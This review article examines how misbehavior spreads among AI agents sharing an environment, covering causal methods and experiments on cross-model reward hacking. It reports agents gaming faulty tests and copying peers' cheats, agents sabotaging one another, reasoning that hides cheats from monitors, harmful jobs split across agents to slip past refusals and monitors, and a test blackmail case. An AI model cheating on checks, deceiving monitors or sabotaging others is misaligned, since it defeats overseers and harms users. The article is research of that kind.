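# Behavioral contagion between different AI models that share an environment

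## What contagion between AI models means and how it is detected

Behavioral contagion between AI models occurs when seeing one AI system do something makes another more likely to do it. The subject concerns agents, which are language models that a developer runs in a loop with tools, a memory and a task to finish. Agents that run on different companies' models, such as Claude, Gemini and GPT, increasingly read one another's messages, code and records. Researchers have mostly tested these models without other agents present. If other agents can change a model's behavior, good results on such tests may not reliably predict how it behaves among agents that run on different models.

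In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited cheating by writing code just to satisfy the test, and gave agents a way to report the fault. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. Vaid then let agents open a file of their teammates' submissions, each labeled "accepted" or "rejected" based only on whether the code passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Nobody retrained the model during the experiment. All the agents ran on the same OpenAI model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a Claude agent would follow a GPT agent, or the reverse.

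### How a peer's text changes behavior

A language model's output depends on its weights, which are the numerical values fixed by training, and its context, which is all the text the model has before it at that moment. The weights stay the same after release, but an agent's context keeps growing as files, tool results and messages are added to the original task. A teammate's code enters the context as text, just as the user's request does. In the case above, a lone agent's context held the problem, the rule and the test file. A team agent's context could also hold a working cheat and the word "accepted", so its output could differ.

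Researchers call this kind of adjustment in-context learning. A model picks up a task, a format or a way of behaving from its context, without any update to its weights. In *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) stress that the change lasts only within the active context. An agent that starts a new context may lose the behavior unless the old text is carried over in notes or stored memory.

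A shared environment is any place where several agents can see what the others wrote or did, such as a chat, a code repository, a market or a simulated town. Behavior can spread through it by several routes, and a researcher who logs only the chat will miss most of them. Agents send each other direct messages. They also leave shared files and memories, which another agent may open long after the author has stopped running. A record of accepted work shows that someone, or some automatic check, approved of the act. Agents can observe each other's actions without any messages, as when an agent in a market sees a rival's price or an agent in a simulated town sees a neighbor steal and go unpunished.

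Contagion in this sense differs from trait transfer through training data, where a developer trains one model on text that another model wrote, which changes the trained model's weights. The model then has the trait in every conversation, even when no other model is present.

### Contagion as a causal effect

Anyone who says that a behavior spread is making a claim about cause. The quantity at stake is a difference between two rates:

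contagion effect = P(behavior, exposure switched on) − P(behavior, exposure switched off)

Exposure means that another agent's behavior appears in an agent's context. The rates with and without exposure must be measured for the same kind of agent on the same task, and the researcher must change only the exposure. The rate without exposure is the baseline rate.

The definition of contagion comes from research on people. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (Ogburn, 2017) uses the example of weight gain among college students. The effect is the expected difference in one student's weight at a given time if a friend's earlier weight had been one value rather than another. Researchers can observe each student under only one of these conditions, because they can't rerun the year. Ferrarotti and colleagues point out that with AI agents, researchers can approximate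 the unobserved condition by editing prompts and replaying interactions.

However, the gap between two groups of agents may not equal the effect of seeing a cheat. The 94% and 4% above appear to come from live teams, where the record contained whatever teammates had submitted on the same problem. If cheating is more tempting on some problems than others, agents that see a cheat will also tend to be working on the more tempting problems. In a later experiment, Vaid wrote the record in advance. Changing it from no accepted cheats to one raised cheating on the same model from 44% to 96%, an increase of 52 percentage points, compared with a gap of 90 in the live teams. The 52-point increase is still very large, and it is the better estimate of the effect of one visible cheat.

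### Four other reasons for agents to act alike

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) starts from the parental question of whether you would jump off a bridge if your friend did. If Ian jumps after Joey, he may have been inspired by Joey's example, he may share the taste for jumping that made them friends, or the bridge may be collapsing under both of them. An onlooker sees two jumps in each case, but holding Joey back would tend to stop Ian from jumping only if Joey's example is what inspired him.

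In a hypothetical example, agents A and B run on different companies' models and maintain a software repository under a rule against switching off failing tests. Across 100 such pairs, A switches off a test in 40 repositories. B then does the same in 24 of those 40 (60%), but switches off a test in only 6 of the 60 where A left the tests on (10%). This gap of 50 percentage points looks like contagion.

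**Shared cause.** Suppose that 40 of the repositories contain a test that no correct program can pass. A cheats in exactly those 40, and B, on its own, would cheat in 60% of them and 10% of the rest. The results are identical to the ones above, yet removing A would not change B's behavior. Vaid encountered a real case of this. A third of the team agents cheated in the first round, when the shared record was still empty and there was nobody to copy. The cause was a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted.

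The shared cause can also be training. Several research groups have found that when agents play a naming game, in which two agents earn points for picking the same word, the whole population settles on one word. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, described such a game to 14 models and found that most could identify it as a coordination game and give the best move after a success. The agents might therefore converge because they were trained on the same literature. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that small groups of agents planted to keep using a different word had overturned established conventions. Agents following a memorized script would have kept the winning word. The planted groups' success rules out a fixed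 script, but not the weaker claim that prior knowledge shapes how agents respond to one another.

Shared causes are hardest to rule out when every agent runs on the same model, because the copies share everything they learned in training. Giving the copies different characters only partly solves this. In *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, a review of social simulation with language models, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) warn that varied starting profiles do not guarantee varied behavior, since all of a model's characters may tend toward the same socially acceptable answers.

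**Selection.** In this case, the B agents choose their repositories. Forty of them have owners who told them to finish fast by any means, and these agents choose repositories where A has already switched off failing tests. They would switch off tests 60% of the time in any repository, while the other, more careful agents would do so 10% of the time. The results match the earlier table, even though A has not influenced the B agents. In Ogburn's human example, Pat and Lee become friends because injuries have ended their running, and both then gain weight, Pat sooner than Lee.

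More data of the ordinary kind will not fix this. Shalizi and Thomas show why with two friends, Ian and Joey. Joey's past behavior carries information about Joey's hidden traits. Because friendship depends on traits, Joey's traits carry information about Ian's, which influence what Ian does next. So Joey's past behavior predicts Ian's future behavior even when neither affects the other, and adding Ian's own past behavior to the analysis does not remove the link. To solve the problem, researchers have to measure the traits that drive either the friendship or the behavior, or else make strong assumptions. For AI agents, the problem is slight in a laboratory, where the researcher forms the teams, and serious on an open platform, where agents choose whom to read.

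In another version, B acts out of **obedience**. A attaches a note to its change saying to switch off failing tests before merging, and B complies as it would with an instruction from its operator. A caused B's act, but B was following an order and might have done the same if A had never touched a test. The distinction matters in practice because a developer can train a model to treat text from peers as information rather than commands, and that training may not reduce copying. Obedience looks unlikely in the coding experiments. Vaid found that 53 of 84 agents copied the cheat when the cheater also endorsed it in the team chat, compared with 54 of 84 without the message. An endorsement is weaker than an order, so this result is evidence against obedience but doesn't rule it out.

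**Retaliation.** Finally, suppose the test that A switched off was guarding B's code, and B responds by switching off one that guards A's. A's act again causes a matching act by B, but B is retaliating, not copying. If A had switched off a third agent's test instead, B would have left the tests alone, whereas a copying agent would still have switched one off. Retaliation is most likely to be confused with copying where agents deal with each other repeatedly. In a market, for example, a price cut that follows another may be punishment, imitation or ordinary competition.

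Shared causes and selection make the rate of a behavior differ between exposed and unexposed agents even when exposure has no effect. Obedience and retaliation are real effects of one agent on another, but comparing the two rates does not distinguish them from copying. A convincing experiment therefore has to control both which agents are exposed and what the exposure contains.

### Experiments that separate them

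Randomly assigning exposure controls for both shared causes and selection. If chance decides which agents find a violation in the record, tempting problems and hasty agents will be about equally common in the exposed and unexposed groups, as will other factors that nobody measured.

In a live team, the effect of one agent on another can be hard to define. Ogburn gives the example of three friends, Alex, Andy and Ari, each of whom affects the other two. Andy's effect on Alex has no definite meaning until one also specifies what Ari did. When agents all read each other, it therefore makes sense to assign whole teams to experimental conditions. Agents in a team also supply less information than the same number of separate agents, so a count of thousands of agents can greatly overstate the evidence. Ogburn writes the effective sample size for n agents as n / (1 + b/σ²), where σ² is the variance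 of a single outcome and b is the sum of the covariances between different agents' outcomes, divided by n. If every pair among 100 agents had a correlation of 0.1, b/σ² would be 99 × 0.1 = 9.9, and the 100 agents would provide about as much information as nine independent ones.

Researchers can plant a peer whose behavior is fixed in advance, so that it cannot react to the agent under test and influence runs only one way. This makes the test somewhat less realistic. In the coding experiments, agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but copied cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. A weak result with a hand-made plant may therefore be due more to the plant than to the model.

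Researchers can test which part of an exposure influences a model by holding the content fixed and changing its label. Vaid showed agents identical code labeled "accepted", labeled "rejected" or unlabeled to isolate the effect of approval. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, varied the source instead. Models gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, saw a neighbor's opinion and updated their own, with only the neighbor's number changing. The slope of the response is 0 for a model that ignores its neighbor and 1 for a model that fully adopts the neighbor's view. Five models from 2026 had slopes between 0.15 and 0.43. Yang then replaced the neighbor's opinion with an impersonal number. DeepSeek's slope was 0.50 for the impersonal number and 0.47 for the neighbor, while Claude's slopes were 0.09 and 0.11, respectively. Exposure affected the models' opinions on this task, but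 they moved about as far toward an impersonal number as toward a peer's opinion, which gives little support to the idea of peer pressure.

Yang also tests for shared causes by starting groups from different opinions. If the agents average their views, the group's final opinion follows its starting average, but if they all carry the same belief from training, the group ends in the same place wherever it began. Both kinds of group end in agreement, so agreement alone can't distinguish them. When asked what share of the Earth's surface is water (about 71%), groups of Qwen agents reached the same answer from low and high starting points. DeepSeek groups stayed close to their starting average, however wrong it was.

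The most direct test for contagion between companies' models compares a model's behavior in a uniform population, where every agent runs on that model, with its behavior in a mixed one, where some neighbors run on other models. Emergence World, an experiment with simulated societies of agents, makes this comparison. The model should also be run alone, because copies can influence each other to misbehave too. Suppose, for illustration, that a model breaks a rule in 2% of runs alone, 10% among copies of itself and 30% in a mixed population. Then 8 points of the rise are associated with having neighbors at all, and 20 with having some that run on other models. This design alone can't show which property of the neighbors mattered, because models differ in code quality, manner and number of mistakes as well as in respect for rules. Planting the same violation in both populations would help narrow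 it down.

### What measures of coupled outputs can and cannot show

Some researchers set aside single acts such as cheating and measure how far communication shifts the whole range of agents' outputs. Liu (2026), in *The Contagion Tensor*, sorts each output into categories, so that it becomes a set of probabilities, and computes how far those lie from an even spread over all the categories. The yardstick is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The tensor is the table of these values for every type of input (text or image), every agent and every time step. From it Liu derives a ratio, the coupling amplification factor:

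CAF = average divergence in the condition under study / average divergence in the baseline

The baseline is a group of agents that do not communicate, so a value of 1 means communication made no difference to the average. Liu interprets values below 1 as convergence and values above 1 as amplified coupling.

To use the ratio, a researcher must name a baseline, and Liu's own audit shows why that is useful. In a simulation, agents with image input scored between 1.36 and 1.43 and agents with text between 0.80 and 0.88, so images seemed to amplify the coupling. Liu then switched off the one module of the simulator that handled images differently, and the image average fell from 1.40 to 0.87. Simulated agents that never communicated had shown the same apparent contagion while the module was on, and their ratio returned to about 1 without it.

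Liu models communication by replacing each agent's probabilities at every third step with a blend of 70% its own and 30% the group average. This is arithmetic on the outputs, so no agent has to read anything. It shrinks the difference between any two agents by 30% at that step, whatever models they run on. Agents that already agree have little difference to shrink, which probably explains why, in the runs with real models, DeepSeek agents scored 0.998 when they all had the same persona and 0.880 when they had five different ones.

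The ratio also does not depend on which behavior the agents choose. If five agents are all certain to report a faulty test, but all certain to cheat after seeing a peer cheat, the divergence from an even spread across five categories is 0.61 both before and after. The factor is therefore 1, even though the cheating spread to every agent. Liu acknowledges that the factor measures the degree of coupling, not its direction or desirability, and says it is not a "safety verdict". Liu reports tests on real models for only 5 of 11 conditions.

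A second paper, *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (Liu, 2026), studies something closer to contagion, because each agent's prompt includes a summary of the others' answers. The factor here compares how much an agent's answers shift from round to round. It was 0.803 for five communicating GPT-4o agents and 0.978 without communication. When irrelevant Wikipedia text replaced the peers' answers, it was 1.082, so extra text alone does not produce the effect. The effect faded as soon as the peers' answers were removed from the prompt, which is consistent with in-context learning.

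The paper corrects its predecessor's result for image agents. The earlier work scored image agents running on a real model at 1.717 against a baseline of text agents. The later paper calls that kind of comparison misleading and instead compares image agents with image agents that did not communicate, which gives 0.834 and reverses the sign of the effect. One remaining problem is that the prompts told each agent how heavily to weigh its own answer and its peers', for instance 60% to 40%, so the agents may have simply been following instructions. The prompts also repeated each agent's previous answer, which could stabilize its answers without any peer influence, and Liu had no control for this. Liu attributes DeepSeek's score of 0.034, which looks like near-total convergence, mainly to a forced output format.

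Similar wording is even weaker evidence of contagion. In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, Usman and Williamson (2026) gave agents from four families of open-weight models a feed of earlier posts, ranked by likes from other agents. By the last round, these agents' wording was slightly more alike than that of agents who had seen only the topic, by 0.0082 on a standard measure of textual similarity. Because the feed supplied the posts and the ranking together, the comparison cannot separate their effects. Usman and Williamson claim that the agents' vocabulary converged, but not that the feed captured their opinions in general.

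## Four views of what keeps a mixed population safe

An experiment can show that one agent changed another's behavior without showing what developers should do about it. Four views differ on whether safety depends most on the population as a whole, the training of each model, the text that reaches a model, or the variety of models present. Several authors cited below support parts of more than one view. The predictions follow from each view, but not all of these authors make them.

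### Safety as a property of the population

Models that each pass a safety test can still form an unsafe group. The argument for this has four steps:

1. A developer tests a model by giving it inputs and checking its outputs.
2. In a shared environment, other agents write many of the inputs and build on the outputs.
3. What a model does can therefore depend on what its peers did earlier, and whether its output causes harm can depend on what they do with it later.
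4. Testing each model alone leaves out both kinds of dependence, so a full set of passes does not show that the group is safe.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that two aligned agents can still come into conflict if the people they work for want different things. They call an AI system aligned if it acts on the values and preferences of whoever it works for. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of a Claude model each had instructions to move the same program to a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. Every model that Anthropic tested this way soon turned to sabotage, such as disabling the other agents' accounts. Each instruction was harmless by itself, and a test with one agent on the machine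 would have shown ordinary programming work.

Writing for the same foundation, Anderson (2026) argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that many safety properties do not compose, meaning that a group can lack them even when every member has them. Suppose an attacker wants help with a break-in that any agent would refuse to carry out. The attacker can divide the job into small tasks that each look like routine technical work, and give each task to a different agent. No agent sees enough of the plan to refuse. A monitor that checks the agents one at a time may also miss the attack, since each record looks innocent. Anderson cites a hacking group that used Claude agents this way in an espionage campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025.

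A population can be unsafe even when nothing spreads from agent to agent, as in this case. The agents can all run on the same model, but combining different models can make the problem worse. Hammond and colleagues describe work by Jones and colleagues, who paired Claude 3 Opus, a capable model with strict safeguards, with a weaker, jailbroken Llama 2 model. Some parts of a harmful task need skill, and others need only a model that doesn't refuse to produce harmful content, so each part can go to the model that will do it. The pair generated vulnerable code in 43% of attempts, while the models working alone did so in less than 3%.

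Small errors can also add up. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and checked after each rewrite whether it could still answer ten factual questions about the original. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. An average loss of 6% per rewrite is enough to cause that fall, and a developer might well accept that loss in a single summary. But one model did all the rewriting, so testing that model in a loop would have exposed the fault.

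Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Emergence World* that safety has to be a property of the whole ecosystem as well as of the model, and that certifiers should test models in representative mixtures. Their argument draws on a form of contagion they call normative drift, a change in how closely an agent follows rules after living among agents with other habits. In simulated societies of ten agents at the company Emergence AI, Claude agents committed no explicit violations, such as theft, when they lived only with each other, but three in 8,168 actions when they shared a world with Gemini, Grok and GPT agents. Three violations are weak evidence that the other agents changed the Claude agents' behavior, and the researchers present their observations as illustrations rather than causal claims.

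Other group effects are harder to trace to any member. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that a group can resist human correction even when each member would accept it. Quadir, summarizing research at City St George's, University of London, reports that copies of one model can settle on a word that they disfavor individually. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues described the subject of groups developing their own goals as speculative, and they knew of no example among advanced agents that posed an obvious risk. A year later, Anderson argued that several threats from the earlier literature had become real.

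If the population determines safety, the same model should copy a peer in one mixture of models and ignore that peer in another. A behavior should outlast the agent that started it, because other agents' habits and records keep it going. Its spread should also have thresholds that testing a model alone can't reveal. Akkil and colleagues still consider single-agent tests necessary, but not enough to justify letting a model act autonomously.

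### The training of each model

Bad examples can affect models very differently, which suggests that a model's training matters more than the agents around it. After seeing an accepted cheat, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of Vaid's cases, whereas the OpenAI model in the main experiments nearly always cheated. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave a range of models ten sample solutions from an agent that had learned to cheat during training. Confirmed cheats then made up 85% of Claude Opus 4.7's submissions, 17% of Claude Opus 5's and under 1% of GPT-5.5's. The gap between the two Claude models suggests that a developer can reduce copying from one version to the next, although Hu and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the gap.

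Models also differ in how they respond to other kinds of influence. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models tended to resist self-spreading ideas and that a brief warning made agents almost immune. In Anthropic's experiment with conflicting instructions, 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement. All of these agents faced the same conflict, so the difference must come from the models.

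Developers already aim for this kind of resistance. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave, lists a few things that Claude should never do, however good the argument for doing them. Anthropic hopes these hard constraints will give Claude values that clever arguments and gradual pressure cannot erode. The company also looks for the causes of failure in training. Researchers on its Alignment Science team started from three hypotheses about why Claude 4 had resorted to blackmail in a test: training had encouraged the behavior by accident, other parts of the training had generalized badly, or the safety training had gaps.

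On this view, the main remedy is to train each model to follow its rules even when its peers break theirs. One difficulty is that Anthropic's hard constraints cover extreme acts, such as helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties, but not ordinary misconduct, such as cheating on a coding test. For ordinary misconduct, the company relies on the model's judgment, which a peer's example might sway.

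It is also hard to say which models are robust. Claude Opus 4.7 copied far more than GPT-5.5 in the tests by Hu and colleagues, but Claude Opus 5.5 copied far less than several GPT models in Vaid's tests. The versions differed, and Vaid suggests that the ranking may depend on the setting. Hu and colleagues add that a low rate of copying may mean a model could not recognize or carry out the cheat. That protection would disappear as the model became more capable.

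Finally, training does little to help an agent that is given a harmless-looking piece of a harmful job. The agent can follow every rule it knows and still contribute to the harm.

If training matters most, the amount of copying should depend on the model that sees the cheat, and a robust model should not copy cheating from models in its own family or any other. Cheating should persist only in susceptible agents and stop growing once most agents run on robust models. Good evaluations of single models should then predict fairly well which ones will behave well alongside other models.

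### Peer text as one more input

"Contagion" may be a misleading name for much of what happens when agents read each other's work, because the same text could have come from a manual, a search result or a user. In Vaid's experiments, a teammate's text supplied a working method and a sign of approval.

Neither kind of information has to come from a peer. The sentence about acceptance that prompted the first cheats in Vaid's teams also led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty record and no such sentence. In another experiment, an anonymous snippet of cheating code raised cheating among lone agents from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Attributing the snippet to a teammate whose work had passed made no further difference. Yang's comparison of neighbors' opinions with impersonal numbers fits the same pattern.

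Some apparent cases of contagion may involve no influence between agents. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same model at the same time and asked them to build a game, 18 created a code branch called "mvp-game-loop". They most likely chose the name independently, because they shared a model and a task. Anderson describes a more dangerous shared cause, in which many agents read the same website or work in the same code repository and something in it leads them all astray.

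Anderson also suggests that selection may have played a role among the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents coordinated through a hidden message board, which an agent was unlikely to find unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. So those that joined may have been more open to bad influence than a typical agent.

On this view, testers should find the text that causes trouble and show it to each model in an ordinary test, with no other agents running. The view is compatible with contagion in the causal sense, since a peer whose text led an agent to cheat would still have caused the cheating, but it challenges the claim that only a live population can reveal the weakness. Anderson concedes that single-agent tests might in theory elicit the same behavior, but argues that they cannot show how a larger group would develop or what it could do.

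Finding the right text before deployment is hard. Vaid got weaker results with handmade cheats, which suggests that a test with invented examples could miss most of the problem. The text can also change as it travels. When Hu and colleagues passed code along chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents working on hard tasks, justifications for the cheats became more frequent and more persuasive, so a tester who used only the original cheat would have seen a weaker version.

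If peer text is just another input, identical text should have the same effect whichever model wrote it and whether or not a label names the author. Any behavior the text triggers should stop when the text leaves the context, unless notes or stored memory bring it back. The behavior should spread only as far as the text does, and some of the apparent spread should disappear when researchers assign exposure at random. A single-model evaluation with the right inputs could then reveal every important weakness.

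### Variety as protection

Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Anthropic asked a group of agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity, and they flooded it with programs that requested service 30 times per second. In one run they made 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. One agent doing this would have been a nuisance, but many doing it at once brought the system close to a standstill. Hammond and colleagues see a similar danger in the wider economy, where a few models may power most agents and pass their flaws on to them. One remedy they suggest is to diversify the agents and the models behind them.

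Resistant agents can also slow the spread of a behavior. The reproduction number is the average number of new adopters that each adopter produces. A behavior spreads when this number is above 1 and fades when it is below 1. Suppose six agents read each agent's work, and each has a 30% chance of copying a cheat. One cheat then leads to 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 more on average, so cheating spreads. If three of the six readers run on a model that never copies, the number falls to 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 and cheating dies out.

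The benefit in this example comes from resistance, so six resistant readers would do even better. Variety itself helps when models have different weaknesses. Suppose model A copies only cheating and model B copies only theft, again with a 30% chance. Cheating then has a reproduction number of 1.8 in a population of only A, as does theft in a population of only B. In an even mixture, both numbers fall to 0.9 and both behaviors die out. An operator who doesn't know in advance which weakness will matter is therefore safer with the mixture.

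Anderson makes a related argument about monitors. When one instance of a model goes wrong in a particular context, other instances are likely to follow, so a monitor that runs on the same model may fail when its judgment is most needed. Anderson recommends that monitors always run on a different model, ideally one from another family. Developers usually use a different model, but seldom one from another family. For example, an agent's own judgment and its monitor might each miss 10% of violations. If their errors are independent, only 1% of violations will get past both. If they miss the same violations, 10% will get past both, the same share as without the monitor.

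Good conduct can also spread. In one of Vaid's experiments, an honest teammate's warning in the team chat reduced the number of agents that copied an unlabeled cheat from 54 to 18 out of 84. In Hu and colleagues' chains, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats when the tasks were not too hard. Akkil and colleagues found that Grok agents broke rules in 4.6% of their actions in a world of their own and in 0.4% in the mixed world. They regard this difference as consistent with better-behaved neighbors restraining the Grok agents. Only the Grok result comes from a mixed population, and it rests on a single representative run.

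Variety also has drawbacks. Claude 3 Opus and a jailbroken Llama model did damage together because they had different strengths and limits. Each new model can also introduce a bad behavior that the others lacked. Hammond and colleagues point out that models from different companies are not fully independent, because developers train them on much of the same data. In Emergence World, three of the ten agents in the mixed world survived, compared with all ten in the Claude and Gemini worlds and none in the Grok and GPT worlds. Warnings have limits as well. When the record labeled the cheat as accepted, 82% of Vaid's agents cheated despite a warning.

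If variety protects a mixed population, agents should copy models from other families less than models from their own. A behavior should fade sooner in a mixed population because honest agents dilute it or warn against it, and its reproduction number should be lower than in uniform populations of the susceptible models. Single-model evaluations would help an operator choose models with different weaknesses, but would not show how well the mixture resists contagion.

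### Predictions to test

Showing the same text to several models tests the role of training. Relabeling the text tests whether it matters that a peer wrote it, and changing a model's neighbors tests the claims about populations and variety.

| Point to test | Population | Training | Input | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying across model families | Depends on which other agents are present | Depends on the model that sees the behavior | Same for identical text, whoever wrote it | Weaker between families than within one |
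| Persistence after the first offender leaves | Continues through other agents' habits and records | Continues only in susceptible models | Ends when the text leaves the context | Fades sooner in mixed populations |
| Growth through a population | Has thresholds that tests of lone models miss | Stops once most models are robust | Goes only as far as the text travels | Slows when models have different weaknesses |
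| Value of single-model evaluations | Necessary but not sufficient | Good guide to behavior among others | Sufficient with the right inputs | Useful for choosing a mixture, not for judging it |

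## Whether cheating crosses from one model family to another

Cheating can spread between models from different companies, and a model may copy cheating from another model family far more than from its own. The most direct evidence comes from Hu and colleagues at Meta and Duke University. They trained small open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, until the models cheated on programming problems by writing code that fools the grader. They then showed this code to fourteen other models, including several from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

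### How the small models came to cheat

Hu and colleagues trained four models: two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. They first used about 47,000 invented documents, written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, that described ways to fool a grader and called them misaligned. These stood in for the technical documentation from which a coding model might learn the same facts. The researchers then taught the models to follow instructions, using 50,000 ordinary conversations from which they had removed any that mentioned the cheats.

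The models began cheating during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The tasks were 1,461 hard problems from programming competitions. Passing the automatic tests earned four of the five points, and setting out the reasoning in the right format earned the rest. Flaws in the grader let code that didn't solve the problem earn as much as an honest solution. The instructions didn't mention cheating, and the documents had condemned it, yet all four models were cheating by the end of 500 training steps.

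In another version of the experiment, the researchers left out the documents and described the cheats in the instructions. When they also described cheating as undesirable, the models still cheated, but they started later and cheated somewhat less.

A monitor that read only the reasoning the models wrote before their code would have missed many of the cheats. Among the models trained on documents, the reasoning hid or disguised nearly all of the cheats by Llama and Gemma and about 30% of those by the two Qwen models.

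### What other models did with the code

For the main test, Hu and colleagues used the trained 14B Qwen model and the trained Gemma model as sources. The fourteen target models, which had received none of this training, each worked on 163 new problems in three separate runs. Their instructions described a software team with a library of solutions that had passed the grader, and each target saw three, five or ten of the source's solutions before writing its own. The examples were all for other problems, so a target couldn't copy an answer and had to recognize the method and apply it.

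The researchers counted a submission as a confirmed cheat only if it met three conditions:

1. A detector found one of three known tricks in the code.
2. The code passed the ordinary grader.
3. The code failed a strict grader that the tricks could not fool.

The researchers inspected 400 of the confirmed cheats by hand and agreed with every label. This makes false alarms unlikely, but the definition can miss cheating because it excludes tricks other than the known ones, as well as code that includes a known trick but also solves the problem.

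After ten examples, the share of confirmed cheats varied enormously among the targets:

| Target model | Examples from Qwen source | Examples from Gemma source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Adding examples raised the cheating rate a lot for some models and little for others. When the examples came from Qwen, going from three to ten raised the rate from 9% to 41% for Qwen3-235B and from 52% to 85% for Opus 4.7, but only from 15% to 17% for Opus 5.

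To check that the cheats in the examples caused the copying, Hu and colleagues repeated the test with sources that had missed one stage of training. Examples from sources that had skipped the documents led to no confirmed cheating in any target. With sources that had skipped reinforcement learning, the highest rate in any target was 2.1%. These sources seldom passed the tests, so the researchers gave them extra attempts to collect enough passing code. The targets were still told that the examples were a team's successful solutions, so neither that description nor the difficulty of the problems can explain the high rates in the table.

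Another control suggests that the content of the code mattered more than how the model that wrote it had learned to cheat. The researchers told a Gemma model that had not been trained to cheat to do so and to encourage others to do the same. Its passing code contained cheats about as often as the trained Gemma model's code, and the targets copied both models at similar rates. This fits the view that a peer's text is one more input, although every example in this test came with the same approving label.

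Belonging to the same family did not make copying more likely. The ordinary version of the 14B Qwen model produced confirmed cheats in 0.6% of its submissions after seeing ten examples from its own retrained copy. The other two Qwen2.5-Coder models also stayed below 1%, as did Llama 3.3 70B. Several Claude and Gemini models copied the Qwen source far more than its relatives did. Variety therefore doesn't protect a population by itself, and an operator can't assume that a cheat won't spread from one company's models to another's.

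### Why the Gemma source spread less

The targets copied the Gemma source less often than the Qwen source, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the form of Gemma's cheat. The Qwen source usually put its cheat in a separate file that resembled ordinary, reusable testing code, and the instructions explained how to submit extra files. The Gemma source usually submitted a single command in place of a solution, which a target could easily identify as unrelated to solving the problem.

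A later test supports this explanation. Hu and colleagues replaced the Gemma source with the last of six Gemini 3.1 Pro agents that had passed its cheat along a chain. These agents had justified the cheat in comments, as described earlier, and placed it inside otherwise normal code. With ten examples, switching from the Gemma source to the new one raised the rate of confirmed cheats from 16% to 87% for Qwen3-235B, from 15% to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 19% to 44% for Opus 4.7, but only from zero to 1.4% for GPT-5.5. The new code came from a different model and also looked different, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the comments. It does show that a model that resists a crude cheat may still copy a more plausible one.

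### Plans, shared memory and choices between agents

A model can also pass on a cheat without writing any code. Hu and colleagues had the source models write plans for other models to carry out. They left out GPT-5.5 because filters on OpenAI's service kept them from running this test at scale. Given one attempt per problem and a plan from the Qwen source, Llama 3.3 70B cheated on 16% of problems and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 13%. Neither had produced a confirmed cheat after seeing ten examples of the same source's code. Single attempts using plans from an ordinary Qwen model produced no confirmed cheats.

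These two models could therefore carry out the cheat, even though they hadn't picked it up from examples. A plan describes the method explicitly, which helps a model that would not have recognized it in code. A plan is also close to an order, so the models may have been obeying rather than copying. Opus 4.7 showed the opposite pattern, cheating on 6% of problems when it had a plan, compared with 85% of submissions after seeing ten code examples. The two rates are not directly comparable because not every plan contained a cheat.

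Cheating was more common when the models had several attempts, with the coder able to revise its code after a failure and the planner able to revise the plan. In this setup, the cheating rate with the Qwen planner was 41% for Llama 3.3 70B, 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% for Sonnet 4.6 and 2% for Opus 5. The Gemma planner had much less effect, and no coder's rate exceeded about 6%.

The cheats also spread through shared memory, though at lower rates than through direct examples. A source model and a target model separately solved the same problem in each of twelve rounds. The system saved both submissions and the grader's results to the memory, which the target could consult in later rounds. With the Qwen source, confirmed cheats made up 29% of submissions by Opus 4.7, 16% by Qwen3-235B, 14% by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 11% by Opus 5. GPT-5.5 produced none. The rates may be lower partly because the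 memory started empty and also came to include the target's own honest work.

A model can help another model's cheating succeed without copying it. Hu and colleagues asked models to assign each problem to one of four coders, based partly on how often each coder had passed before. Several models chose the cheating coder more often than they chose an honest version of the same coder. In another experiment, a model combined four coders' submissions into a final answer. Cheats almost never reached the final answer if an honest coder had also passed the tests, but they did so more often when no honest coder had passed, especially when Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro combined the submissions.

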